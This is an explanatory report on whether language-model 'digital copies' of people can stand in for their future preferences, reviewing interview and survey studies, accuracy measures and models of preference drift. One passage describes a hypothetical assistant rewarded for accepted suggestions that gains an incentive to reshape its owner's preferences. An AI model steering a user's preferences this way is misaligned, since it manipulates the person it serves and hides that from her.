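# Whether a digital copy of a person can serve as a reliable proxy for their future preferences

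## What a digital copy of a person is and what it would have to predict

A digital copy of a person is a language model meant to answer as that person would, based on records such as their interviews, survey answers, messages or stored memories. Researchers and companies also call it a digital twin, a digital persona or a simulation. Companies use digital copies to stand in for survey respondents, answer colleagues' questions, and draft and send messages. Some medical ethicists have proposed using them to work out which treatment a patient would want when the patient can no longer say. In all these uses the copy is a *proxy*, meaning that someone uses its answer in place of the person's own. Often the copy has to predict what the person will want months or years after the records end.

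In an invented example, a woman sets up an assistant with her last five years of email, calendar entries, messages and purchases. It books her travel, declines invitations for her and buys her household goods. It does well in the first month, picking late flights because they are cheaper, turning down breakfast meetings and large parties, and reordering the right coffee. Two years later she has a small child and a new job. She now wants the flight that gets her home before bedtime, can only meet people at breakfast, and would happily go to a large party if other children were there. Unless someone has given the assistant new records, it still books late flights and turns down breakfast meetings and large parties.

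That assistant is a *snapshot*, a copy built from records up to one date and never updated. The *horizon* is the time between a copy's last record and the moment for which it must predict the person's preference. The horizon for the woman's assistant is days or weeks in the first month and two years by the end. Fresh records shorten the horizon for most daily decisions, but not for decisions with long-term effects. If she asks an assistant that read her mail this morning to sign a three-year lease, it must still predict what she will want up to three years from now.

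The word *preference* covers tastes, values and choices, which change for different reasons. Tastes are likings that need no further justification, such as a liking for window seats or strong coffee. Values are the standards by which she judges options across many situations, such as keeping promises or putting family before work. A choice is what she picks from the options in front of her, with the money, time and information she has at that moment. Because choices depend on circumstances as well as tastes and values, a choice can change while the values behind it stay the same. The woman may have always put family first. Before the birth that meant phoning her mother on Sundays, and now it means taking the early flight. A copy with a perfect account of her values would still predict the wrong flight if it had no record of the child.

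An assistant mostly has to predict people's choices, but researchers mostly test digital copies on attitudes. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) found that interviews and surveys improved predictions of people's survey answers and personality traits, but not of their choices in economic games played for real money. The researchers have since rerun the study with newer models.

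### How a language model comes to answer as one person

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Developers have three main ways to adapt a general model to one person. The simplest is to put the person's records in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours. They then gave a model each person's transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, and told it to imitate that person. The much shorter prompt in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) contained a participant's details, up to seven messages the participant had already rated, and an instruction to predict the next rating and stay faithful to the old ones. The second way is retrieval, in which the system keeps the records outside the model and fetches those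 that look relevant to each question. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the answer can then be only as good as the search. The third is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on the person's own text and so changes its internal parameters. It takes a lot of data from one person, costs more, and can teach the model chance patterns in that data. Developers commonly train a small add-on module for each user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) replaces that training with a second network that generates the module directly from a user's profile.

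New information added to the prompt or the store can take effect at the next question, whereas fine-tuned parameters don't change until someone trains them again. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now keep some memory of a user between sessions. An ordinary assistant account therefore already contains material for building a copy.

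### The objection to the word "twin"

In engineering, a "digital twin" is a virtual model of a physical thing, such as an aircraft, that is continuously updated with data about the thing's present state. By this definition, a car's dashboard display qualifies, but a static three-dimensional model does not, however exact its geometry. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) argue in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* that calling personalised language models digital twins overstates what they provide.

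They then ask what "twin" could mean for a person and arrive at three readings, each more demanding than the last:

- On the *behaviourist* reading, the copy's output must be recognisable, to the person or to people who know the person, as something the person might plausibly have said.
- The *representational* reading adds that the copy must have access to the memories and experiences behind the person's views, and must act as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends.
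- The *phenomenal* reading adds conscious experience resembling the person's own.

They conclude that current systems meet none of these. Their main evidence on the behaviourist reading is an experiment by Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a model on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and put the same ten questions to the model and to Dennett. Experts on Dennett's work and readers of a philosophy blog could largely tell the two apart. The model was a version of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, so this evidence is the part of their case most likely to be out of date. Their argument about time, that people change while a trained model is a "frozen snapshot", does not depend on the quality of the model. It applies fully to fine-tuned parameters but only partly to a product that keeps reading its owner's mail.

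But even the behaviourist reading sets the wrong test for a proxy. Annoni and colleagues ask only for plausible resemblance, not the exact reply a person would give in a specific context, since real replies vary with mood and recent conversation. A proxy has to get the specific choice right, because the flight it books is either the one the person wants or not. A copy can also sound like someone without choosing as they would. In Fast Company Middle East's *I met my AI twin—and now I’m in an existential crisis*, a reporter tested an assistant called Sentience and found its imitation of the reporter's writing almost uncanny. But when asked what the reporter believed about the afterlife, the assistant mentioned a religious upbringing, then withdrew the remark under questioning because it had no record of one.

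They suggest that a copy of the philosopher Derek Parfit might guess that he enjoyed photography because many people of his demographic do. The guess would be right for the wrong reason if he was drawn to it by, say, his many trips to photograph Venice. Reasons matter to a proxy because they show when a prediction no longer holds. Suppose the woman has always refused breakfast meetings because of an hour's commute, and her new office is ten minutes away. A copy that relies only on her past refusals will keep refusing, while one whose records include the reason has some chance of getting it right.

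### Predicting, advising and deciding

How reliable a copy must be depends on how its answer is used. When copies are used to predict how a group will respond, nobody acts on any single copy's answer. Simile, a start-up in Palo Alto, sells this service. The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026) reports that the health company CVS used Simile's copies of 400,000 real people to study how to get patients to take their medicine, and that on 30 July 2026 Simile was announcing US$200 million in new funding at a valuation of US$2 billion. Simile's founders include Park and two of his co-authors on the interview study, so they have a commercial interest in the method. If thousands of copies err in random directions, the errors largely cancel and the overall percentage can still be right, but errors that lean the same way distort it. Park and colleagues measured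 several of these systematic errors, including biased averages, answers bunched too closely together and exaggerated experimental effects. Richer records reduced these errors but did not remove them.

An advising copy gives its answer to someone who then decides. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes two business uses: a podcast host's double holds about 100 conversations a day, and a retail analyst charges US$30 a month for access to his. A harder case is the proposed predictor of treatment preferences, whose output relatives would hear before choosing for a patient who cannot speak. An adviser can be wrong fairly often and still be useful if the listener knows when to discount its advice. The copy therefore needs *calibration*, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence turn out right about 80% of the time, and it should show whether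 any record supports an answer. But Annoni and colleagues warn that relatives may defer to a system that mimics someone they love, even when they have relevant information that it lacks.

A deciding copy's answer takes effect unless somebody steps in. Twin1 AI, which launched publicly on 20 August 2026, sells companies a model of each worker's knowledge and judgement that can answer questions and act on the worker's behalf. SiliconANGLE's *Twin1 AI raises $20M* (2026) reports that the law firms Linklaters, Orrick and Dechert use the product and that its controls include human sign-off. Sentience likewise requires its owner's approval before completing any action that involves other people, though an owner can also publish a version that answers strangers unsupervised.

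Average accuracy is a poor standard for this job. An assistant that makes twenty small decisions a day and gets 95% of them right makes about one mistake a day, and the harm depends on which decision it gets wrong. The wrong coffee matters little to the woman, but a declined job interview might harm her a great deal. A copy that decides for her therefore needs a known error rate for each kind of decision, weighed against how much harm a mistake would do and how easily she could undo it. She also has to be able to find the mistake, and she may never notice that an invitation was turned down in her name.

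A copy with a narrower job would have less to predict. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) describes a "delegate", a partial copy that handles one limited task for a limited time and finishes by reporting back to the original. The delegate does not have to follow the person over the years. The proposal is conceptual, and Brunet has not yet tested how long or broad a task a delegate could manage.

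### Four ways a copy can fail

A copy may never have matched the person. Sometimes the records lead to errors. Sentience credited the Fast Company reporter with starting a Girl Scout troop and appearing on a billboard in Times Square, but both details came from emails about other people. A copy may also give the average person's answers, which is harder to notice. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that copies' responses drifted towards the mean, reducing the differences between individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing, and many of the models' predictions stayed close to what one would guess about anybody. GPT-4, first released in 2023, came closest to being an exception. Low average error is weak evidence of a good copy in such tests, since most people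 score near the average. If the woman has ordinary tastes, a copy can seem accurate even if it contains almost no information about her.

Or the copy matched, and then the person changed. *Preference drift* is a real change over time in what someone wants, as opposed to *measurement noise*, the variation in people's answers that reflects no change in what they want. Drift leaves behind *stale preferences*, recorded wishes that the person no longer holds. Brunet gives a compact way to see why even an excellent copy is exposed to this. Write σₜ for a person's inner state at time t, cₜ for the situation, xₜ for events with lasting consequences, and oₜ for what the person says or does. Then

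oₜ ~ P(· | σₜ, cₜ)  and  σₜ₊₁ ~ K(· | σₜ, cₜ, xₜ)

where "~" means "is drawn from the probability distribution". P turns a state and a situation into behaviour, and K turns today's state into tomorrow's. A snapshot captures, at best, P and the state on the day the records stop. Suppose it also had K, the woman's exact manner of changing. It would still go astray, because the birth and the new job are events x that happened to her and not to it.

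Brunet infers that comparing a copy with what the original did six months later is a category error, and that one should instead ask whether the copy is a believable version of who the person might have become. That test may suit a copy meant for conversation, but it does not suit a proxy, because the woman needs the flight wanted by the person she did become. Brunet's argument does support asking a copy for a range of possible answers, with probabilities, when it has to predict far ahead. Giving the model the date may not help much, since *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* found that cues about time had only a small effect.

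In other cases the preference did not exist when the records were made. Two years ago the woman had no view on nurseries, or on whether to work four days a week with a small child at home. In the afterlife question, the reporter presumably had an upbringing and Sentience only lacked the record of it. But a longer archive would not contain the woman's answer, and asking her at the time might have produced only a guess. The copy will probably answer anyway, by extrapolating from her values or falling back on what similar people tend to say. Its answer may turn out to match the preference she later forms, but that preference does not yet exist when the copy answers.

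Finally, the copy may change the preferences it is supposed to predict. Suppose that in its first year the assistant turned down a few too many evenings with one old friend. The friend stopped asking, the woman got used to staying in, and she now says that she prefers it. A check against her present answers would score the assistant as correct. Ordinary mistakes that she adapts to are enough to cause this, without bad intent or unusual design. The risk grows if the company rewards the assistant for how often she accepts its suggestions, because an owner with narrower habits is easier to please. The assistant then has an *influence incentive*, which means that its objective gives it a reason to change her preferences instead of serving them. Asking her would not reveal whether the assistant changed her preference, since she cannot know what she would have wanted if the friend had kept asking.

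## How a copy is built and how closely it matches the person today

A copy that does not match a person on the day its records end has little chance of matching her two years later. Park and colleagues measured this initial match. Their participants were interviewed in the summer of 2024 and then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey that covers work, religion, abortion, public spending and trust in institutions. They also completed a personality questionnaire, played five games for money and took part in five short experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The November 2026 version of the study uses the same human answers but new copies built on Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's current models.

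The researchers asked a copy up to four questions per prompt and varied only the records about the person that the prompt included. The least detailed version listed age, gender, race, political ideology and party. Others contained a short self-description, the interview transcript, the person's answers to other survey questions, or both the transcript and the survey answers. To keep a copy from looking up an answer, the researchers removed the question being predicted from the survey records and dropped 27 survey questions that the interviewer had also asked, which left 150 questions to score. In a trial with 64 participants, accuracy barely changed between the model's lowest and highest reasoning settings.

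### What a score of 72.8% means

The table shows how often each method picked the answer the person had given. The last two columns are simple calculations from the first.

| Method | Answers matched | As a share of people's own retest | As a share of the gap between the most common answer and the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Copy from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
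| Copy from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Copy from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row shows the *test-retest agreement*, or how often people gave the same answer both times. It is a sensible yardstick because a copy can't reasonably be expected to match an answer that the person would not have repeated. Dividing a copy's accuracy by this figure gives its *normalised accuracy*. For the best prompted copy, that is 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or about 92%. In the first version of the study, copies built from interviews alone scored 85% on this measure.

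Normalised accuracy makes copies look better than they are, because it starts from zero and no sensible method scores anywhere near zero. Someone who knows nothing about the participants, and gives the most common answer for all of them, already gets 75%. A fairer calculation takes that free score away from both sides:

(72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 ÷ 20.2 ≈ 67%

The copy gets about two thirds of the way from guessing with no knowledge of a person to matching their answers as consistently as they repeat them. A copy built from interviews alone gets halfway. One built from demographics alone, the kind of profile an advertiser holds, barely improves on guessing.

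To see what the interviews add, the researchers had a model check 200 participants' transcripts against each survey question. The transcripts stated the answer to about 10% of the questions, and stated or clearly implied it for 41%. For instance, one participant had been on disability benefits for about 17 years, which implies that they have no supervisor at work. The transcripts covered 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and 24% of those about social or moral attitudes. Survey answers filled some of these gaps, because a person's views on one social issue are a good guide to their views on others. This is probably why interviews and survey answers work better together than either does alone.

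The gains from more interview material shrink quickly, though. Deleting a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it by less than one point. The content of people's answers mattered far more than their wording, so making a copy write in its owner's style does not by itself bring it closer to her views.

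The fine-tuned model in the table can be built only for questions that many other people have already answered. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, on other participants' records and their answers to the same questions it would later face, so it could learn which answers tend to go with which life stories. The same training with demographics alone reached only 62.2%, so the model's accuracy depended mainly on the records. A travel company could use this method for seat preferences, but nobody could use it for a decision that only one owner faces.

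### Choices with money at stake

The games are the part of the study that most resembles what an assistant does, since participants chose between options and could be paid according to their choices. In one game, a participant divided $5 with a stranger. In another, four people each decided how much of $4 to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and split equally among them.

In the games, the richer records did not help. With every choice placed on a scale from 0 to 1, copies built from demographics missed the person's choice by 0.27 on average, and copies built from both interview and survey missed it by 0.29, a difference that could be due to chance. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When people repeated the games two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21, so their choices had some stability that the copies did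 not capture.

One reason is that the interviews contained little information about how someone would play. The model that checked the transcripts found a basis for inferring this in only 5.5% of cases. When a record lacks this information, the copy falls back on the language model's defaults. Given no information about anyone, the model put half of its money into the common pot. Every kind of copy put in an average of between 54% and 61%, while real participants averaged 74%. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate, the records did move copies away from the default. Demographic copies cooperated 98% of the time and the fullest copies 70%, compared with 64% for people, but the fullest copies still poorly predicted which individuals would cooperate.

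The copies were asked to predict how people would share small sums with strangers, which is an unusual task, and they had no record of how each person had handled money before. The assistant with five years of its owner's purchases is better placed to predict which flights and coffee the owner will choose. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of observed behaviour to what people say about themselves.

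### The Columbia mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Columbia University, got much weaker results from a different test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and sharing news articles. They compared each participant's answers with those of a copy running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

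The copies came from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. Each person's answers run to about 128,000 characters. In the dataset's own tests, the copies reproduced most of the classic experimental effects. One exception was the sunk-cost experiment, which tests whether people persist with something because they have already paid for it. There, the copies showed the reverse of the human effect.

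For the new studies, Peng and colleagues scored a copy by how far it was from the person's answer, relative to the length of the scale:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the copy answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This is more lenient than the exact match used for the General Social Survey, and it produces high scores almost automatically. The average results were:

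| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record (over 500 answers) | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving a copy hundreds of a person's answers did not make it measurably more accurate than giving it 14 demographic facts, and made it only 0.014 more accurate than giving it no information. The full record clearly improved the correlation, but 0.197 is still low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

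### How accuracy can be high while correlation is low

Accuracy measures how close the copies' answers are to people's answers. Correlation measures whether the copies give higher answers for the people who gave higher answers. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. The two measures can give different results. Suppose the woman with the travel assistant and three of her colleagues rate, from 1 to 7, how much they would pay to avoid a late flight, and two companies each supply copies of all four.

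| Person | Real answer | Company A's copy | Company B's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First colleague | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Second colleague | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Third colleague | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| The woman | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| **Accuracy** | | **0.75** | **0.75** |
| **Correlation** | | **0.32** | **0.99** |

Both companies' copies are off by 1.5 points on average, so both have an accuracy of 0.75. Company A's copies answer near the middle of the scale, where no answer can be very wrong, and hardly distinguish the four people. Company B's copies put the four people in the right order, but every answer is too high. A third company could also score 0.75 without any records by answering 4 for everybody.

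Market researchers often need the correlation, because they want to know which customers are keener than others. The woman doesn't care where she ranks among her colleagues. She needs the copy to give the answer she would give, so the useful measure for her is how much more accurate the copy is than the average answer. In this example, the difference is zero for both companies.

Correlation still helps her judge whether the copy makes any real use of her records and whether it can be improved. If Company B has real answers from other customers, it can see that its predictions for this question run 1.5 points too high and lower them all, which would raise its accuracy to 0.92. Company A can't correct its predictions this way.

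### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how each team calculates its correlations. Peng and colleagues take one question at a time and correlate across people. For their main personality result, Park and colleagues take one person at a time and correlate across that person's five trait scores, so a copy's score rises if it reproduces which traits tend to be high in people generally. Interview copies score 0.83 by this method and only 0.56 when the correlation is across people.

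But 0.56 is still much higher than 0.197, so the method of calculation can't be the whole explanation. A newer model isn't a good explanation either. Park and colleagues originally used GPT-4o, which is older than the GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues used. Changing to Claude Opus 5.5 raised accuracy on the General Social Survey by about four points for every kind of copy, but the advantage of the full records over demographics barely changed, from 12.1 points to 12.4. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1.

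How closely a copy matches the person seems to depend most on what it is asked. The clearest evidence comes from the study by Park and colleagues, which changed only the task and kept the same people, records and model. Across people, interview copies had a correlation of about 0.57 on survey questions with ordered answers. This figure estimates the correlation between the attitudes underlying the answers, so it is somewhat higher than an ordinary correlation would be. In the money games, the average correlation was 0.11, lower than in the mega-study. The General Social Survey is about settled attitudes and facts of life, which the interviews and surveys also recorded. The mega-study mostly put people in new situations that their records didn't cover.

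Peng and colleagues also reported five ways in which their copies distort people, and Park and colleagues tested their own copies for the same five. Two of these matter directly to an individual owner. One is that copies answer too much as the model would for anybody. In the mega-study, full-record copies were closer to a copy with no information than to the real person. On the General Social Survey, demographic copies agreed with the uninformed copy 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Copies with both interview and survey data agreed more with the person (73%) than with the uninformed copy (64%).

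The other is stereotyping, in which a copy gives the answer expected of the owner's demographic group. The fullest copies, which had both the interview and the survey, again did better. On questions close to the material in those records, they agreed with the person slightly more often than with the demographic prediction (73% against 69%). Copies with only the interview or only the survey agreed slightly more often with the demographic prediction.

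Results were mixed on the remaining three distortions. Peng and colleagues found that copies were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In the other study, fuller records cut the gap between education groups from 6.9 points to 2.7, which is no larger than the gap in how consistently those groups answer. Copies in both studies tended to view other people more favorably than their originals did, except for copies built only from interviews. The fifth distortion is that copies behave more rationally or knowledgeably than people, and fuller records did not reduce it in the money games.

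New questions are also more trustworthy than famous ones because a model may have learned the famous results in training. In the mega-study, copies showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with whichever option is preselected) in a well-known published experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the published result was in their training text. The General Social Survey is just as public, so a model may well have learned how Americans in general answer it, but it can't have learned how a particular participant answered. The gain over guessing the most common answer is therefore better evidence than the raw score.

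### Do copies beat the average answer?

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) makes that comparison for four public datasets, including the mega-study and its parent dataset. The prediction for each person's answer to a question was the average answer of the other participants, so it used no information about that person. It beat the copies in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In the mega-study, the average scored 76.9 and the copies 75.8.

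This also explains how the same copies could look good in one paper and poor in another. *Twin-2K-500* compared its copies' accuracy with people's retest accuracy. Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction puts the copies at 89% of that retest accuracy. The average answer reaches 92.6% of it.

To find out what the copies were missing, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into four parts:

yₚᵢ = mᵢ + aₚ + bₚᵢ + eₚᵢ

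Here yₚᵢ is person p's answer to question i, and mᵢ is the average answer to that question. The term aₚ is the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, bₚᵢ is their lasting inclination on that particular question, and eₚᵢ is measurement noise. Suppose people on average rate early flights 3 out of 7. The woman rates most things half a point higher than others do, and she rates early flights a further two points higher because of her child's bedtime. She also happens to be in a good mood, which adds another half point, so her answer is 6.

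Separating bₚᵢ from noise requires asking the same people the same questions twice, which *Twin-2K-500* did about four weeks apart. With the question averages removed, 54.8% of the variation in answers came from bₚᵢ, 6.4% from aₚ and 38.8% from noise. Most of what distinguishes a person's answers is therefore specific to the question and lasts at least a few weeks. The copies recovered only about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's earlier answer to the same question, which the copies never saw, recovered 58%.

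The copies' predictions did draw on each person's record. When Ahn and colleagues paired each participant with the predictions made for someone else, the weak link between predicted and real deviations from the average disappeared. Richer records also strengthened the link. The mega-study copies accounted for 0.1% of the variation in the real deviations with no information, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record, still far below the ceiling of roughly 61%.

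The copies may fall short because the records lack the relevant information or because the language model fails to use it, and both seem to be true. In the mega-study, a simple statistical model trained on the same records, together with other participants' answers to the target question, accounted for 9.0%, about twice as much as the copy, so the records contain information that the language model doesn't use. But 9.0% is still low, and Peng and colleagues found a similar limit with a more flexible method. Even after it was trained on 650 participants' answers to each question, its predictions had a correlation below 0.29 with new participants' answers. Over 500 answers to well-established psychological and economic questions apparently do little to predict how someone will react to an unfamiliar situation.

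However, how well the copies captured the question-specific part of people's answers varied greatly by question. The part they recovered amounted to 13.4% of the variation on ten items about support for government policies, but only 0.4% on 29 items about other things, even though people's answers to those items were nearly as stable. A person's politics are a good guide to their views on the ten policies, but are very little help in predicting how they will respond to a puzzle about risk.

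The results of Park and colleagues fit this pattern, although their data were not among the four sets. On the General Social Survey, their fullest copies beat the most common answer by 13.5 points, but in the money games the same copies did no better than the average choice. Richer records help when they contain something relevant to the question, and more pages about other matters add almost nothing. A folder of old boarding passes would help the woman's assistant book a flight more than a long interview about her childhood would, but neither may be much use for choosing a nursery.

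Fine-tuning has the same limit. Ahn and colleagues compared a model before and after training on human answers in two of the datasets. In the mega-study, training widened the typical spread of the copies' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But in both datasets the trained copies captured less of what was particular to each person. Recovery of the question-specific part fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variation in the mega-study, and from 5.7% to 0.5% in the other dataset. This may be because the gains from fine-tuning don't carry over to new questions. In a third dataset, models fine-tuned on 170 experiments did well on those experiments, but on 40 they had not seen they did no better than a model without fine-tuning, or worse. The fine-tuned model that reached 75.2% on the General Social Survey had been trained on questions from that survey.

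The comparison with the average is slightly unfair to the copies, because an average exists only after other people have answered the question, whereas a copy can answer a question nobody has asked before. Measured by correlation, the mega-study copies did about as well as a conventional model trained on about 180 people's answers to each question. That saves a researcher from recruiting 180 people, but it gives a copy's owner little reason to let it answer for her.

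### Copies are more consistent than people

Park and colleagues ran the interview copies of 200 participants twice with identical settings. The copies gave the same answer both times to 96% of the General Social Survey questions, while the participants gave the same answer to 80% when asked again two weeks later. The figures were 92% and 58% for the individual personality items, and 89% and 53% for the money games.

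Because of this consistency, running a copy again is almost useless as a check on its accuracy. The interview copies were wrong on about 31% of the survey questions but changed only 4% of their answers between runs, so at least 26 of every 31 wrong answers must have come back unchanged. An owner whose assistant gives the same answer every time may mistake that consistency for reliability.

It also hides the owner's hesitation. Suppose the woman accepts four dinner invitations out of five, depending on how tired she is. A copy that always accepts will be right 80% of the time, but it won't show that her answer varies. Her own answers on two separate evenings would agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). So the copy can match her more often than she matches herself, even though it can't predict which invitations she will decline.

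For the same reason, 79.5% is not a true upper limit on the General Social Survey. If every question had two options and everyone wavered equally on all of them, a copy that always gave the person's usual answer would score about 88%. If people were instead firm on some questions and answered the rest at random, the limit would stay at 79.5%. The real limit for two-option questions lies between these figures, so a normalised accuracy of 92% may overstate how close the copies come to the best possible score. Telling noise from real change in people's answers is a separate problem.

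Making copies less consistent would not fix this. In a run with 100 participants, copies built on the older GPT-4o repeated their answers on 79% of questions, close to the participants' 81%, but they were less accurate than the newer copies. Their answers varied because the model's output varied, and nothing suggests that they varied on the same questions as the participants' answers did.

A better approach is to ask the copy how likely each answer is. Park and colleagues did this for 200 participants, and the stated probabilities were well calibrated on average. Copies built from interview and survey records had 28% lower squared forecasting error than a baseline that used the whole sample's distribution of answers. For copies built from demographics alone, the reduction was 3%. The demographic copies were also well calibrated, so calibration alone does not show that a copy can predict what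 a particular person wants. If 60% of a demographic group would say yes, a forecast of 60% for every member is well calibrated but does not distinguish those who would say yes from those who would say no.

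## How much preferences change, and what that costs even a perfect copy

Even a copy that answered every question exactly as a person would on the day it was made would become less accurate over time, because it wouldn't share her later experiences. How much less accurate depends on how much people's preferences really change, which is hard to measure because their answers also vary randomly when their preferences stay the same.

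### What time costs a perfect snapshot

Let θ₀ stand for a person's true preference on some question today, and θₕ for their true preference h years later. The answer they give at that later time, yₕ, also contains measurement noise:

yₕ = θₕ + eₕ

The *reliability* of the answers, R, is the share of the variation in answers between people that comes from real differences in what they want. If R is 0.76, noise accounts for the other 24%. Drift is measured separately by ρ(h), the correlation across people between their true preferences today and h years later. It is 1 if nobody changes, and it falls as people change in different directions.

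A perfect snapshot goes on answering θ₀ for ever. Its correlation with what people say h years later is

√R × ρ(h)

Here ρ(h) accounts for drift and √R for the noise in the later answer. Even on the first day the correlation is below 1, because nobody can predict noise. A real copy is also partly wrong about today. If its answers have a correlation of q with people's true preferences on the day the records end, its correlation with their later answers is

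q × √R × ρ(h)

as long as its errors have nothing to do with how people later change.

The survey results of Park and colleagues give values for R and q. On General Social Survey questions with ordered answers, people's answers two weeks apart correlated at 0.76. Answers from copies built from both interviews and surveys correlated with people's answers at 0.74, after a correction for noise. No study gives a single value for ρ, so the table uses an illustrative 0.95 a year, which compounds to 0.95 × 0.95 after two years.

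| Years since the records ended | ρ(h) | Perfect snapshot | Copy with q = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

In this example, a perfect snapshot loses about as much accuracy over five years as today's copies lose to their own errors on the first day. If preferences follow a bell curve, then on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the perfect snapshot would match someone's answer about 84% of the time at first and 74% after five years. The real copy would go from 72% to 67%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

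The same reasoning applies to the *carry-forward baseline*, which predicts that a person will repeat their last answer to the same question. The old and new answers both contain noise, so their correlation is R × ρ(h), which is 0.76 at the start and 0.59 after five years. Drift reduces this correlation and the copy's by the same factor, so at any horizon the copy beats the old answer only if q is higher than √R, which is 0.87 here.

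The condition about errors may fail in practice. Suppose a copy wrongly predicts that the woman with the travel assistant prefers early flights, because most people her age do. After her child is born, she does prefer them, so the copy's prediction becomes correct. Because copies lean towards typical answers, they may lose less accuracy than the formula implies if their owners become more typical with age, and more if their owners become less typical.

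A perfect snapshot answers only as the woman would today, so it is not the best possible predictor. Someone who knew she was pregnant could guess that her taste in flights was about to change, and predict her later preferences more accurately. Correlation also misses any change that people share. If parenthood lowered every new parent's liking for late flights by two points, ρ would still be 1, but every snapshot would be two points too high.

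### A decline that levels off

Multiplying by 0.95 every year assumes that nothing pulls preferences back as they drift, so today's preferences eventually become useless for predicting later ones. Long-term studies of personality show a different pattern. *Patterns of Continuity* (Fraley and Roberts, 2005) reanalysed 3,218 retest correlations from 124 groups totalling 50,207 people. For neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and distressed, the correlation between infancy and later ages dropped quickly at first, then levelled off at around 0.2 to 0.3. The correlations were much higher in adults.

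Fraley and Roberts also show that a single retest correlation says little about how long a snapshot of someone's personality stays useful. Retest correlations for adult personality average about 0.65, and Fraley and Roberts drew two curves that both fit those data. One falls to zero, which would eventually make a snapshot useless, while the other levels off at about 0.55, which would let it keep most of its value for decades.

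Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, used a model that allows for such a floor. In the notation above, it is

ρ(h) = 1 − c × (1 − sʰ)

where c is the share of the true differences between people that can change at all, and s is how much of that changeable part carries over from one year to the next. The correlation falls towards 1 − c and stops there. They estimated c at 17% for personality traits, and at between 42% and 56% for life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood.

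The next table compares three versions of ρ(h), with s chosen in each so that all three equal 0.95 after one year.

| Share that can change (c) | ρ after 1 year | ρ after 5 years | ρ after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (steady decay) | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 17% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Which version is right hardly matters for a three-year lease, but it matters more than anything else in the formula for a treatment decision based on twenty-year-old records.

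For personality, even 0.95 in the first year is probably too pessimistic. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) starts from correlations of 0.72 to 0.85 over 20 years, removes the noise, and arrives at a yearly stability above 0.99. At an earlier estimate of 0.98 a year, a perfect snapshot would still correlate at 0.79 with people's answers after five years. But these figures describe broad traits such as how outgoing someone is, and a choice such as which flight to book can change while the traits stay the same.

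### Telling lasting change from noise

Suppose the woman rates large parties 6 out of 7 in one survey and 3 in the next, two years later. She may now like parties less, or she may have filled in the second survey after a bad week. We can't tell which from two answers, but a third would help. If her preference has changed for good, her next rating should be near 3. If the drop was temporary, her rating should return towards 6. Three answers from one person are still weak evidence, because noise can produce any pattern, but the patterns become informative across a thousand people.

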